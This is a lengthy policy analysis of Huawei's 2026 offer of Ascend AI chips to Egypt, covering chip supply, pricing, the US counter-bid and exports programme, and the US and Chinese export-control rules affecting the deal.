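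DeepSeek made the best-known attempt to train a model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help on site, but they could not complete a training run for the model, R2, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, Epoch AI reports. DeepSeek is one of China's most capable AI companies, so a first-time foreign customer has reason to worry about training on the chips.

Huawei has had more success with its own models. Its researchers reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. So large-scale training on Ascend is possible, at least for teams with direct access to the chip's designers. Buyers should discount this evidence a little, though, because it is Huawei's account of its own chips. Both cases predate the 950DT, and Egypt's project would probably be smaller and simpler than either.

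Ascend has a better record in inference than in training. Xu said Huawei's teams worked in early 2025 to make the 910B and 910C keep up with a surge in use of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). It still relies largely on Nvidia for training.

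This division of labour does not fit well with Huawei's offer to Egypt, which puts 1,408 of the 2,008 chips, or 70 per cent, into the training cloud. If Egypt asked for a trial first, the trial would need to include a complete training run on the 950DT. Egypt might also reserve the right to use more of the 1,408 chips for inference.

### Can Huawei spare 2,000 chips?

The order is tiny compared with Huawei's total output. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 consists of about 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. The 950PR is related to the 950DT but is cheaper and has slower memory. Egypt's 2,008 chips would be about 0.6 per cent of the 950DTs. By September Huawei had installed more than 1,000 large systems based on the 910C, up from a little over 300 a year before, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend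 960 supernode* (2026). Each system holds up to 384 chips, so the Egyptian order has about as many chips as five full systems.

But Chinese customers want far more of these chips than Huawei can make. DeepSeek's plan alone would take half of the 950DT production that Epoch AI estimates. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that the 910C had sold out there by late August. According to Huxiu, Xu told journalists that Ascend production was still far from meeting domestic demand and that Huawei had no plans for a full push abroad for now. He told suppliers to go faster and make more.

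Suppliers can't easily do that. SMIC can't buy the chip-printing machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, so it must repeat steps on older equipment to get fine enough detail. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for Rubin. Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, acknowledged in September that China couldn't make enough advanced chips to keep up with demand. Huawei also needs some of the same capacity for its phones.

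The memory shortage affects the 950DT most, because the 950PR uses a slower, more plentiful kind of memory. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese memory makers can supply enough for about 240,000 950DTs in 2026, and that smuggled memory could support another 80,000, though it calls the smuggling figure highly speculative.

The memory shortage has pushed up the price of the 950DT. Reuters reported on 10 September that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) per card, 20 to 50 per cent more than two months earlier. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg report, put the increase at 60 per cent. At 250,000 yuan each, 2,008 cards would cost about 500 million yuan ($75 million), excluding servers, networks and the building. These are prices for Chinese customers, and Huawei may have offered Egypt a different price.

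Ascend may not be the cheaper option. Epoch AI assumed a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, and calculated that Nvidia's chip gave about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar. At the price Reuters reported, Nvidia's advantage grows to more than six times. Epoch AI calculated that the two chips were level on memory bandwidth per dollar, but at the Reuters price Nvidia's would provide almost twice as much. Azzam's description of Huawei's processors as less expensive may still be right for older models, or for a buyer who gets a large discount from Huawei.

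Timing could be a bigger problem than quantity. In the October account, Xu said that large systems built from the 950DT were still in testing and that volume supply was due at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. But ServerNews describes a 950DT cluster in Shanghai, with room for up to 1,024 chips, that Huawei and China Telecom started in September. It also calls the November cluster the first, which is hard to reconcile with the September date unless the Shanghai cluster was an early test installation. A 12-month project in Egypt would need its chips during 2027, when supply should be better.

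Huawei could therefore deliver 2,008 chips without much effect on its total output, but Chinese customers wanted all of those chips. In 2025, when the 910C was scarce, Huawei offered foreign buyers only its second-best model, according to The Next Web. It offered Egypt the 950DT before volume production had begun, which suggests that it either expected supply to improve quickly or wanted a foreign customer badly enough to disappoint some Chinese ones.

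The chips might no longer be Huawei's best by the time they reached Egypt. Huawei plans to have the 960DT ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than it first announced, and the 960 series will have twice the computing power and memory of the 950, according to the company's roadmap. Egypt could reasonably ask for the newer chip or a lower price on the older one.

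## How did the United States respond, and why?

When the Trump administration learned of Huawei's offer, the State Department contacted companies including Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a joint rival bid. None of the three has said publicly that it agreed, and no report up to early December 2026 confirms that an American group submitted a formal bid. The Commerce Department's new programme for promoting this kind of export wasn't ready in time.

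### What the State Department did

A joint bid makes sense because Huawei was offering a whole system, and Microsoft could add cloud software and AI services to the chipmakers' accelerators. But Nvidia and AMD are direct rivals, and such a small project would hardly need both, so the department may only have been finding out who was interested. Because it has no chips to sell, it had to persuade private companies that a minor order in a country they had mostly ignored was worth pursuing.

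Microsoft's refusal to comment and the silence of the other two don't reveal much, since companies rarely discuss a bid they are still considering. The department's spokesperson called Egypt one of dozens of countries it was talking to, and said Washington was willing to help other governments build and use AI while respecting their sovereignty. The mention of sovereignty was probably meant for governments that fear depending on American suppliers. The department also pointed to the administration's export programme, but would not say whether federal money was available for Egypt, according to The Next Web.

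Al-Eqtisadiah noted that it was still unclear whether Washington would restrict how Egypt used American technology. Restrictions could have mattered a great deal to Cairo, because Huawei's package included recognition software. Washington has also warned that using certain Huawei accelerators without its approval can bring legal penalties, but nobody has reported whether American officials raised this with Egypt.

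The day after Bloomberg's article, Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* (2026) reported that Washington was still only exploring a response. In mid-September, Lee wrote of a "rival offer" but did not name its members or its price. By then Egypt's communications minister had met an American consortium of data centre developers, and Egypt had announced the Nvidia-based centre, a private project outside the tender. American companies may therefore have won a place in Egypt without bidding against Huawei.

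### Where Egypt stood before August 2026

Washington had paid little attention to Egypt's AI plans until then. Its AI diplomacy in the region centred on the Gulf, where the deals were much larger. In May 2025 the administration was discussing letting the Abu Dhabi company G42 buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips over several years, according to *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025). That is at least a thousand times the computing power Huawei offered Egypt.

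The Gulf states could pay for enormous data centres, so American companies went there. Export policy followed a similar pattern. Adeli describes a Biden-era plan that would have sorted countries into fixed tiers, with 18 trusted partners at the top. The Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025 and has since negotiated access country by country. In July 2026 it moved the United Arab Emirates into the same export category as America's closest allies. Egypt has been an American security partner for decades, but Biden's plan would have left it outside the top tier, and it had no comparable deal under Trump.

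The gap has since widened. In November the Commerce Department agreed to let tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips go to Qatar (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

The United States had little to show Egypt elsewhere in Africa either. The Biden administration had presented an American data centre in Kenya as a model for its AI diplomacy on the continent, but Al-Eqtisadiah reports that the project has run into trouble. In July 2026 officials warned that the Commerce and State departments also had too few staff for their growing commercial diplomacy, according to the news agency IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). An understaffed department dealing with dozens of countries will tend to notice a small tender only when a competitor bids for it.

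### The American AI Exports Program

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which told the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program within 90 days. The aim was to spread American AI abroad and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The department announced the launch on the last day allowed, 21 October, according to *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, by the law firm Baker Botts.

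Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and some confusion in the rollout. Companies could not apply until 1 April 2026, more than eight months after the order.

The programme tries to solve a practical problem. Huawei can offer a government most of a working system in one contract, whereas American companies tend to sell separate parts of it. Commerce therefore asked them to form groups, or consortia, and propose "full-stack" packages. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists five layers that each package must cover. If a health ministry wanted help reading X-rays, for example, the layers might be:

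- **Hardware:** the accelerators, servers, storage and networks, or a cloud service that provides them.
- **Data:** the systems that collect the X-rays and label them for training.
- **Models:** the AI model that looks for signs of disease.
- **Security:** protection against people stealing the model or tampering with it.
- **Applications:** the program a doctor opens to see the result.

The Commerce Department's examples of applications include defence, government administration, healthcare and education. An American package could therefore serve some of the same uses as Huawei's, if Washington was willing to license it.

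#### Who can take part

An American company headquartered in the United States must lead each group. Foreign companies can join, but the rules exclude any member, subcontractor or local partner based in or controlled by a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. For instance, an Egyptian engineering firm could help install the machines unless a Chinese company owned most of it.

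Commerce presumes that the hardware has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. Nvidia could have trouble meeting this threshold because TSMC makes many of its chips in Taiwan, but Commerce can approve a package that falls short.

The owner of the AI model must normally be at least 51 per cent American too. A group may use a foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, if a qualifying American company adapts and supports it, but Chinese open-weight models are not allowed. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the main hardware or model for a package sold to its own country, so an Egyptian developer might be able to provide the Arabic model for Egypt's package.

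#### What financing is available

Commerce's approval puts a package on a list that American diplomats show to foreign buyers, and gives the sellers priority when they ask other agencies for help. The approval itself includes no funding, and each agency still applies its own lending standards. According to the call for proposals, approval guarantees neither financing nor an export licence.

Applicants can say which kinds of federal support they would like. The main financial ones would work roughly as follows in Egypt.

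| Support | How it could help an Egyptian project |
|---|---|
| Direct loan | The US government lends the buyer part of the purchase price |
| Loan guarantee | A bank lends the money, and the US government covers some or all of its loss if the buyer doesn't repay |
| Equity investment | The US government buys a share in the company that owns the data centre |
| Political risk insurance | Investors receive compensation if, for example, a government seizes the building |
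| Feasibility study | The US pays experts to work out the site, power supply and cost before anyone commits |

Loans and guarantees would most likely come from the Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign buyers pay for American goods. The Development Finance Corporation can invest in projects and insure them against political risk, and the Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies.

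The chips in a matching offer would use little of this money. At the price Epoch AI assumes, the 265 to 480 B300s needed to match the rated speed of Huawei's chips would cost $11 million to $19 million. Matching the total memory bandwidth would take about 1,000 chips, or $40 million. Servers, networks, software, the building and years of support would add far more, and those are the costs where a cheap loan could make a difference.

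#### Why it could not help in August

Egypt's tender fit the programme's criteria well. The call for proposals favours markets where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. But Commerce had stopped taking applications on 30 June, and it had not yet approved any packages when Bloomberg published its article in late August.

Those applications were also for standing packages that any country might buy. Commerce planned a separate "on-demand" route for groups pursuing a single deal, which would have suited Egypt much better, but it opened for applications only on 30 November, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). The State Department was free to support companies outside the programme, and its calls to Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft look like an attempt to arrange itself what the programme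 would later do routinely.

#### What it had delivered by late 2026

American companies were interested in the programme, and IANS reported 78 applications, three times as many as officials had expected. Commerce had planned to check each application within 14 working days and decide within another 60 days, so the last decisions should have come in the second half of September. It named the first 33 packages on 16 November, about two months later. By then the administration had begun calling AI "Super Intelligence" and had renamed the programme the American SI Exports Program.

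The Next Web reported in August that the programme had not produced any deals. The November list gave American diplomats something to offer, but being listed only allows a package to be marketed. A buyer still has to choose it, find the money and wait for any required licence.

The packages won't all suit a country like Egypt either. The software company Salesforce, for example, is offering AI agents that handle office tasks. Stan writes that they run on the company's cloud, which uses infrastructure in the United States. The agents might help a ministry answer letters from the public, but they would be a poor replacement for a data centre in Egypt.

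### The case for countering a small sale

The administration treats AI exports as a contest that only one country can win. "This is a race America has to win," David Fogel, a Commerce Department official, said in July. Someone who sees it that way will worry about any Huawei sale, but there are also more specific arguments for responding to the company's bid in Egypt.

#### A first customer would prove demand

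According to Al-Eqtisadiah's version of the Bloomberg report, winning the contract would give Huawei evidence of real foreign demand for its AI chips and a strong position in Africa's second-largest economy. Egypt would also be a valuable reference customer, because officials in other countries who are nervous about Huawei's Ascend chips could ask Egyptian officials whether they work.

How much a sale would prove depends on the terms. If Egypt paid the full commercial price, other suppliers would have reason to worry. If Huawei gave a huge discount or a Chinese state bank provided most of the money, the sale would mainly show that Beijing was willing to pay for a foothold. Even a full-price sale would not help Huawei win other buyers if the cluster kept breaking down.

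An American win in Egypt might delay Huawei's first export by a few months, which would be a modest benefit. Huawei has also been pursuing customers in Malaysia and South Korea, and foreigners can already rent its newest chips over the internet.

#### The supplier could stay for years

Adeli makes the broadest argument for responding. The company that supplies the chips may also supply the software, maintenance, security and later generations of hardware, and a government that builds its AI systems around one supplier can end up depending on it for years. Adeli sees the 2,008 processors as only the beginning of a contest over which technological "ecosystem" Egypt will join.

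This is the most convincing reason for Washington to care, although the chips themselves are probably not what would make it hard for Egypt to leave Huawei. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia shows that a skilled team can switch chips, and a new government cloud would at first have little of the finely tuned code that is hardest to move.

The applications could be harder to replace than the accelerators they run on. Suppose a police force spent three years connecting its cameras and records to iFlytek's software and trained thousands of officers to use it. A few specialists could replace the accelerators, but changing the software would disrupt the whole force's work. An American offer consisting mainly of faster chips would not match this part of Huawei's package.

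#### Huawei has done this before

Huawei's rise in telecoms, which The Next Web cites as a precedent, also began with small orders. Many American officials remember that by the time Washington began urging other countries to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, a lot of them already depended on its equipment and faced large bills for removing it. Responding early to a small AI order looks easier than trying to get Huawei removed after countries depend on it.

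Eric Olander, editor in chief of the China-Global South Project, a research organisation, told CNN that Chinese AI could spread by a similar route, through the telecoms, cloud and hardware networks that Chinese companies have already built in emerging markets. He said Huawei and others might profit from the services around it. Egypt Independent's *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026) carried his comments. Huawei has worked in Egypt for decades, so it already has the local staff and official contacts that an American consortium would need to find.

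The comparison with telecoms has a serious weakness, though. Huawei could make telecoms equipment in large quantities and sell it cheaply, but it can't yet make enough Ascend chips for China, let alone enough to take over markets abroad. Nvidia's chips also offer far more computing power for the money. If Huawei's production catches up in the next few years, the comparison will become much more persuasive.

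### The case against

Few people have publicly argued that Washington should let Huawei have the Egyptian contract. The arguments for it rest mostly on Huawei's production figures and on how governments bargain.

#### The order is tiny

In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia took about 45 minutes, on average, to ship as much computing power as Huawei offered Egypt. On this view, the contract will not noticeably change the American or Chinese share of the world market, so senior diplomats should spend their time on more important work.

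People who favour a response generally accept that the order is small. Channel Insider argues that a first deployment could still lead to bigger government and business contracts across Africa and the Middle East. That is reasonable, but it depends on Huawei having the chips to fill those later orders. Huawei's Eric Xu has said the company has no plans for a full push abroad for now, so the evidence favours the sceptics for 2026, though 2028 is harder to predict.

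#### Each chip sent abroad is one fewer for China

The United States has spent years trying to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek can't use an Ascend chip that Huawei has sent to Cairo, so perhaps Washington should let Huawei export some of its scarcest processors.

The shortage is real, so for now a chip sold abroad does mean one fewer in China. But the effect would be tiny, because the whole Egyptian order equals about 1.3 per cent of the 160,000 chips that DeepSeek plans to install at one site in Inner Mongolia. It would be inconsistent to call 2,008 chips too few to matter in Egypt and then count them as a useful loss to China. The argument would be stronger if Huawei were exporting 100,000 chips a year, but by then it would probably have solved its supply problem, and exports would no longer reduce the number of chips available at home.

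#### American hardware may run Chinese models

Winning the contract might also achieve less than Washington hopes. Chinese open-weight models are free to download and run on Nvidia's chips. According to the CNN analysis, they accounted for more than 54 per cent of use on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, in one week of September 2026, up from less than 15 per cent a year earlier. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models, so their habits are not typical of governments. Still, the export programme can exclude Chinese models from the package it sells, but that would not stop an Egyptian ministry from installing one later.

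A supporter of the programme could reply that the hardware matters more than the model. Egypt could replace a downloaded model in an afternoon, and the model's Chinese developer would earn nothing from it and have no control over the machines. This seems right to the extent that Washington mainly cares who builds and maintains the data centre. It is less reassuring if the aim is for the world to use American AI.

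#### A counter-offer rewards countries for inviting Huawei

The last objection is that other governments could conclude that the quickest way to get Washington's attention is to invite a Chinese offer. Egypt had been a low priority for American AI diplomacy, but the State Department started calling chip companies after Huawei made its bid. Channel Insider pointed out that an American bid would give Egypt competing offers from two technology ecosystems, and so more bargaining power. That is good for Egypt, but it could become expensive for the United States if dozens of countries sought competing offers in the same way.

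The programme's rules add to the risk because Commerce favours markets where the buyer is choosing between American and Chinese technology, which gives governments a reason to make sure there is a Chinese bidder. Yet favouring markets without Chinese competition would waste money, because public support has the most effect where an American company would otherwise stay away or lose, such as in a tender with a serious Chinese bidder. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argued that the administration should use the programme as a tool of statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway.

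There is little evidence so far that governments are inviting Huawei to bid simply to attract American offers. They also can't be sure whether the United States will respond with a cheap loan or with pressure. In 2025, Malaysia distanced itself from a project using Huawei chips after the White House objected.

Whether the American offer is subsidised also matters. If Nvidia and Microsoft sold Egypt a data centre on ordinary commercial terms, Egypt would gain a choice of supplier and American taxpayers would lose nothing. A heavily subsidised loan would reward Egypt for inviting Huawei and give other governments a reason to do the same.

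## What do US and Chinese export rules allow Egypt to buy?

Egypt can buy Nvidia or AMD chips only if the US government licenses the export. It could order Huawei's Ascend chips without asking Washington, but BIS, which runs US export controls, has warned that using them may break American law even outside the United States. China is tightening its own rules, so Huawei might need Beijing's approval for part of the project.

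### Nvidia and AMD chips

American export law sorts countries into groups. Group A covers various kinds of partner, and Group D covers countries that worry Washington. The official table of these groups, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011), lists Egypt under D:3, for chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, for missile technology. There is no sign that Washington has since removed Egypt from D:4. The United Arab Emirates moved from the restricted groups to A:5 in July, according to Adeli.

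Egypt is a long-standing US security partner, but it needs a licence to buy chips, even for a translation app, because it is in country group D:4, the missile technology category. When BIS extended its chip controls beyond China in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it applied the licence requirement to three existing country groups, D:1 (national security), D:4 and D:5 (China and other countries under a US arms embargo).

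BIS decides which chips count as advanced using a score called total processing performance (TPP). The score is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. If a chip works at several precisions, the highest result counts. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for Egypt, as do some weaker chips with high performance for their area. The scores below are calculated from the ratings given earlier.

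| Chip | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 6,200 |
| Ascend 950DT | 7,800–8,800 |
| Ascend 910C | 12,500 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 |

Egypt couldn't avoid the requirement by settling for an older Nvidia chip. The A100, which came out in 2020, scores 4,992.

#### How a licence application works

The exporter applies for the licence, so Egypt would depend on a company such as an American server maker to make its case. The process has four main steps:

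1. The exporter tells BIS which chips it wants to ship, how many, who will own and operate them, and what for.
2. BIS checks the application and has nine days to send it to other departments, usually State, Defense and Energy.
3. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal.
4. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials from the departments, and then to more senior officials if necessary.

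The regulations allow 90 days for the whole licensing process, not counting time BIS spends waiting for more information from the exporter. A large or politically sensitive order can therefore take much longer. BIS doesn't normally publish individual licences, so outsiders may never see the terms.

#### What conditions could Washington attach?

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed the agency to approve some chip sales to China that it would previously have expected to refuse. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters must certify that there are enough of the chips for American customers, have an independent American laboratory test the chips, check who the buyers are, and guard against unauthorised remote access.

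These conditions don't apply to Egypt, and the first two would make less sense there. The customer and remote-access checks are much more likely in an Egyptian licence, because Washington's main worry about third countries is that Chinese companies will use the chips installed there. BIS could also require regular reports, allow inspections or forbid the owner to move the chips to another site. It could limit use by the police or armed forces, though American officials have not said whether they would ask for that in Egypt.

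A data centre could also seek approval in advance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes a scheme that BIS extended to data centres in October 2024. An operator that met strict physical and cybersecurity standards could receive chips under one general authorisation instead of a new licence for each shipment, which would suit a centre expanding in stages. The Biden administration reorganised the scheme a few months later under its AI Diffusion Rule, so an Egyptian operator would first have to check which version, if any, still applied.

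### What replaced the AI Diffusion Rule?

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, sorted countries into tiers. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country and controlled the export of some AI models' weights, or parameters. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

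Replacing the Diffusion Rule took eighteen months, and in the meantime exporters had to work out which older requirements still applied. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which BIS issued on 31 May, confirmed that advanced chips for any company with a Chinese parent still needed a licence, even if the company was in a country that had needed no licence before the Diffusion Rule. Exports of advanced chips to Egypt had needed a licence since 2023, so the rule's collapse did not give Egypt unrestricted access to American chips.

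BIS formally cancelled the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The new rule restores the earlier licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also extends the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up in China.

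Egypt is now worse off than those five countries in one respect. American companies can send chips to their own data centres there without a licence, provided the exporter reports the shipments. The exemption does not seem to extend to group D:4, which includes Egypt. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence but would need one for the same machines in Cairo. The licence requirement would slow down the sort of American offer the State Department was trying to arrange.

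### What the November rule means for the Nvidia-based centre

The new rule is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power on chips they can't buy. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on Nvidia chips in another country without anyone shipping a chip to China.

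An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another D:5 country. BIS set the threshold at 12 million TPP, the combined score of about 760 H100s or 220 B300s. It reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

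This matters for Egypt because Cassava, an African technology company, will run the Nvidia-based centre and rent out its chips. Cassava, Vodafone Business and the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric agreed in September to build the centre with an initial capacity of 20 megawatts, according to *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* (Williams, 2026). The chips already need a licence because they are going to Egypt, but the new rule also limits whom Cassava can rent them to afterwards.

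At the world average of about 1,500 H100s per megawatt, 20 megawatts could power the equivalent of 30,000 H100s. Chinese customers would reach the threshold by using about 2.5 per cent of that. A phone maker with a Chinese parent and a factory in Egypt could probably run a customer-service chatbot and stay well below the threshold, but a Chinese AI developer training a sizeable model would easily exceed it.

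Several details of the rule would affect how Cassava runs the business:

- **Local subsidiaries count.** An Egyptian company with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese, so Cassava would need to check who ultimately owns its customers.
- **Linked sites count together.** If Cassava shared workloads between its Egyptian centre and sites in other countries, it would have to add up Chinese use across all of them.
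- **Later changes count.** The owner or operator may need a licence if a centre that opened with only Egyptian customers later takes on large Chinese ones.
- **Foreign-made servers count.** Putting an American chip into a server built elsewhere does not take it outside the rule.

Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue doing so. The Egyptian centre is too new to benefit much from this. But Cassava should find the rule easier to follow than an established operator would, because it can write the ownership checks into its first contracts.

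The rule does not prevent the Egyptian government from using the Nvidia-based centre, and BIS's summary mentions no automatic disqualification for countries that also buy from Huawei. But officials have considerable discretion in licence reviews and might ask whether Huawei staff could access the American machines. That question would be easier to answer if the two systems had separate buildings, networks and staff.

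BIS has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It could restrict their exports to the United States, tighten chip licensing for them or move them to a more restricted country group. Egypt is already in a restricted group, so the first two are the more serious threats. The details could still change, because BIS is taking comments on the rule until January.

### Can Egypt legally use Ascend chips?

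If Egypt bought Huawei's chips, Huawei would ship them from China, and no American company would be involved in the sale. The US government still claims authority over the chips because of how Huawei probably designed and made them.

BIS set out its argument on 13 May 2025, in *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). It has four steps.

1. **US law covers the chips.** Advanced Chinese chips probably depend on American design software, or on factory machines that are themselves products of American technology. Under US rules, that can be enough to bring a foreign-made chip within American export law.
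2. **Someone needed a licence to make them.** The designer would have needed one to send the design files to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send back the finished chips. The involvement of certain companies on the Entity List could create a further requirement.
3. **They probably didn't have one.** BIS concludes that designing or making the chips likely involved at least one violation, unless the companies can show that they had permission.
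4. **Later users can be liable too.** General Prohibition 10 forbids people to deal in an item if they know that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it.

The last step works a little like a law against handling stolen goods, under which a buyer can be guilty without having stolen anything. The forbidden activities include ordering, buying, financing, transporting, storing, using and servicing the item, according to the text quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025). The ban could therefore apply to an Egyptian ministry that ordered the chips, a bank that lent the money and an engineer who repaired the servers.

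The prohibition depends on what the buyer knows. A distant buyer would normally have a good defence, since an official in Cairo can't see which machines a factory in Shanghai used. But *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) explains that BIS put everyone on notice by publishing the guidance. The law firm Freshfields adds that having reason to know about a violation can be enough. After so much publicity, Egypt could hardly claim that it had never heard of the problem.

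BIS advises buyers to ask their supplier whether the US government authorised both the transfer of the design to the factory and the delivery of the finished chip. Huawei is unlikely to have such permission. If it refused to answer, the buyer would have more reason to suspect a violation.

The weakest part of the argument is that BIS presumes a violation rather than proving one for each chip. Its guidance uses words such as "likely" and "high probability". The suspicion is strong for the 910C, because TSMC reportedly made much of the chip's silicon for a company it was not allowed to supply. For newer chips made by SMIC, BIS would have to rely more on the American technology in SMIC's equipment. If Chinese factories eventually manage without that technology, the argument will be much harder to make.

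#### How BIS changed its wording

BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, a phrase that The Decoder and many other outlets repeated. It soon revised the announcement to warn industry about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models.

The change made the claim less certain but didn't limit it to the United States. The guidance itself doesn't contain the original phrase, but it still warns people and companies "in the United States and abroad". Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* treats the guidance as, in effect, a ban on foreigners using the named chips. Freshfields writes that such dealings may break the rules, which is closer to what BIS wrote.

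#### Does the guidance cover the 950 series?

BIS named three Ascend models, the 910B, 910C and 910D, so Egypt would face the most obvious risk if it chose the 910B for the inference clusters. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips* says the original Ascend 910 is not affected, because Huawei bought it legally from TSMC in 2019 and 2020.

The 950 series is not on the list, which BIS published four months before Huawei announced its plans for the 950DT. But BIS described the list as illustrative and said the same presumption applies to any Chinese company's chip that meets a performance threshold of 4,800. The 950DT scores at least 7,800. Huawei is also still on the Entity List, and SMIC still depends on foreign equipment. Egypt should therefore assume that BIS would treat the 950DT like the three named models, though BIS has not said so.

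Under the guidance's one exception, BIS will not pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyse its technical capabilities, for example by taking it apart. A trial in which Egyptian engineers ran government models on several Ascend servers would probably fall outside the exception, which BIS wrote for evaluating an individual chip. Huawei could reduce the risk by running the trial in China, but running models on the chips remotely might still count as using them.

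#### Has anyone been punished?

Coverage of the Egyptian bid mentions no case in which BIS has penalised a foreign buyer of Ascend chips. This is weak evidence of leniency, because investigations can take years and often stay secret, and with no known foreign sales, BIS has had almost nobody to penalise. Egypt might be the first real test of whether Washington will enforce its rules.

Chinese companies have kept buying Ascend chips in large numbers despite the guidance. They have less to lose than Egypt, because the US already denies them most of the chips they would prefer.

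US law allows up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each deliberate export violation. The Compute Law Blog puts the maximum civil penalty at $374,474 per violation, but BIS can charge twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. At the Chinese prices reported in September, Egypt's 2,008 chips would cost about $75 million, so a civil penalty could in theory reach about $150 million.

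American prosecutors are very unlikely to charge the Egyptian state, and they would struggle to collect a fine from it. The companies involved in the project are easier to punish. BIS can bar a company from receiving American goods and technology, which could ruin an Egyptian contractor that also installs American servers. A bank that deals in dollars would have to consider the risk before lending to the project. Even without a formal case, Huawei's 12-month plan could take longer or become more expensive if enough contractors are nervous about working on it.

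Washington could also pressure Cairo directly. Egypt's armed forces rely heavily on American equipment, and the Nvidia-based centre needs American licences. In Malaysia, a White House objection seems to have been enough without any announced penalty.

Such pressure could also backfire. Mohamed Azzam told Alhurra that American restrictions may lead developing countries to buy whatever non-American systems they can get, even slower ones. This is most likely where Washington threatens a buyer without offering American chips. If Egypt could quickly get a licence for Nvidia chips, it would find the legal risk of choosing Huawei much harder to justify.

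### What could China do?

Broadband Breakfast noted that the guidance appeared days after American and Chinese negotiators reached a trade deal in Geneva. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls. On 21 May 2025 it warned that any organisation or person who carried out the American measures, or helped to, might be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

That law lets Beijing refuse visas, freeze assets in China and bar Chinese companies from doing business with a target. It also lets Chinese companies sue in Chinese courts. An Egyptian bank that refused to finance Huawei's project and cited the American guidance could, in principle, face action in China. Its risk would depend mostly on how much business it did there.

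Egypt could probably avoid this problem by citing price, performance or delivery dates if it rejects Huawei's bid. Governments often reject bids for these reasons, and Beijing would find it hard to call that enforcement of American law. Publicly saying that it had turned Huawei down to comply with BIS would be much riskier.

#### China's proposed export controls

Beijing may also restrict what Huawei can offer. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which involve AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. The additions include technologies for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Huawei proposed to build a computing cluster in Egypt.

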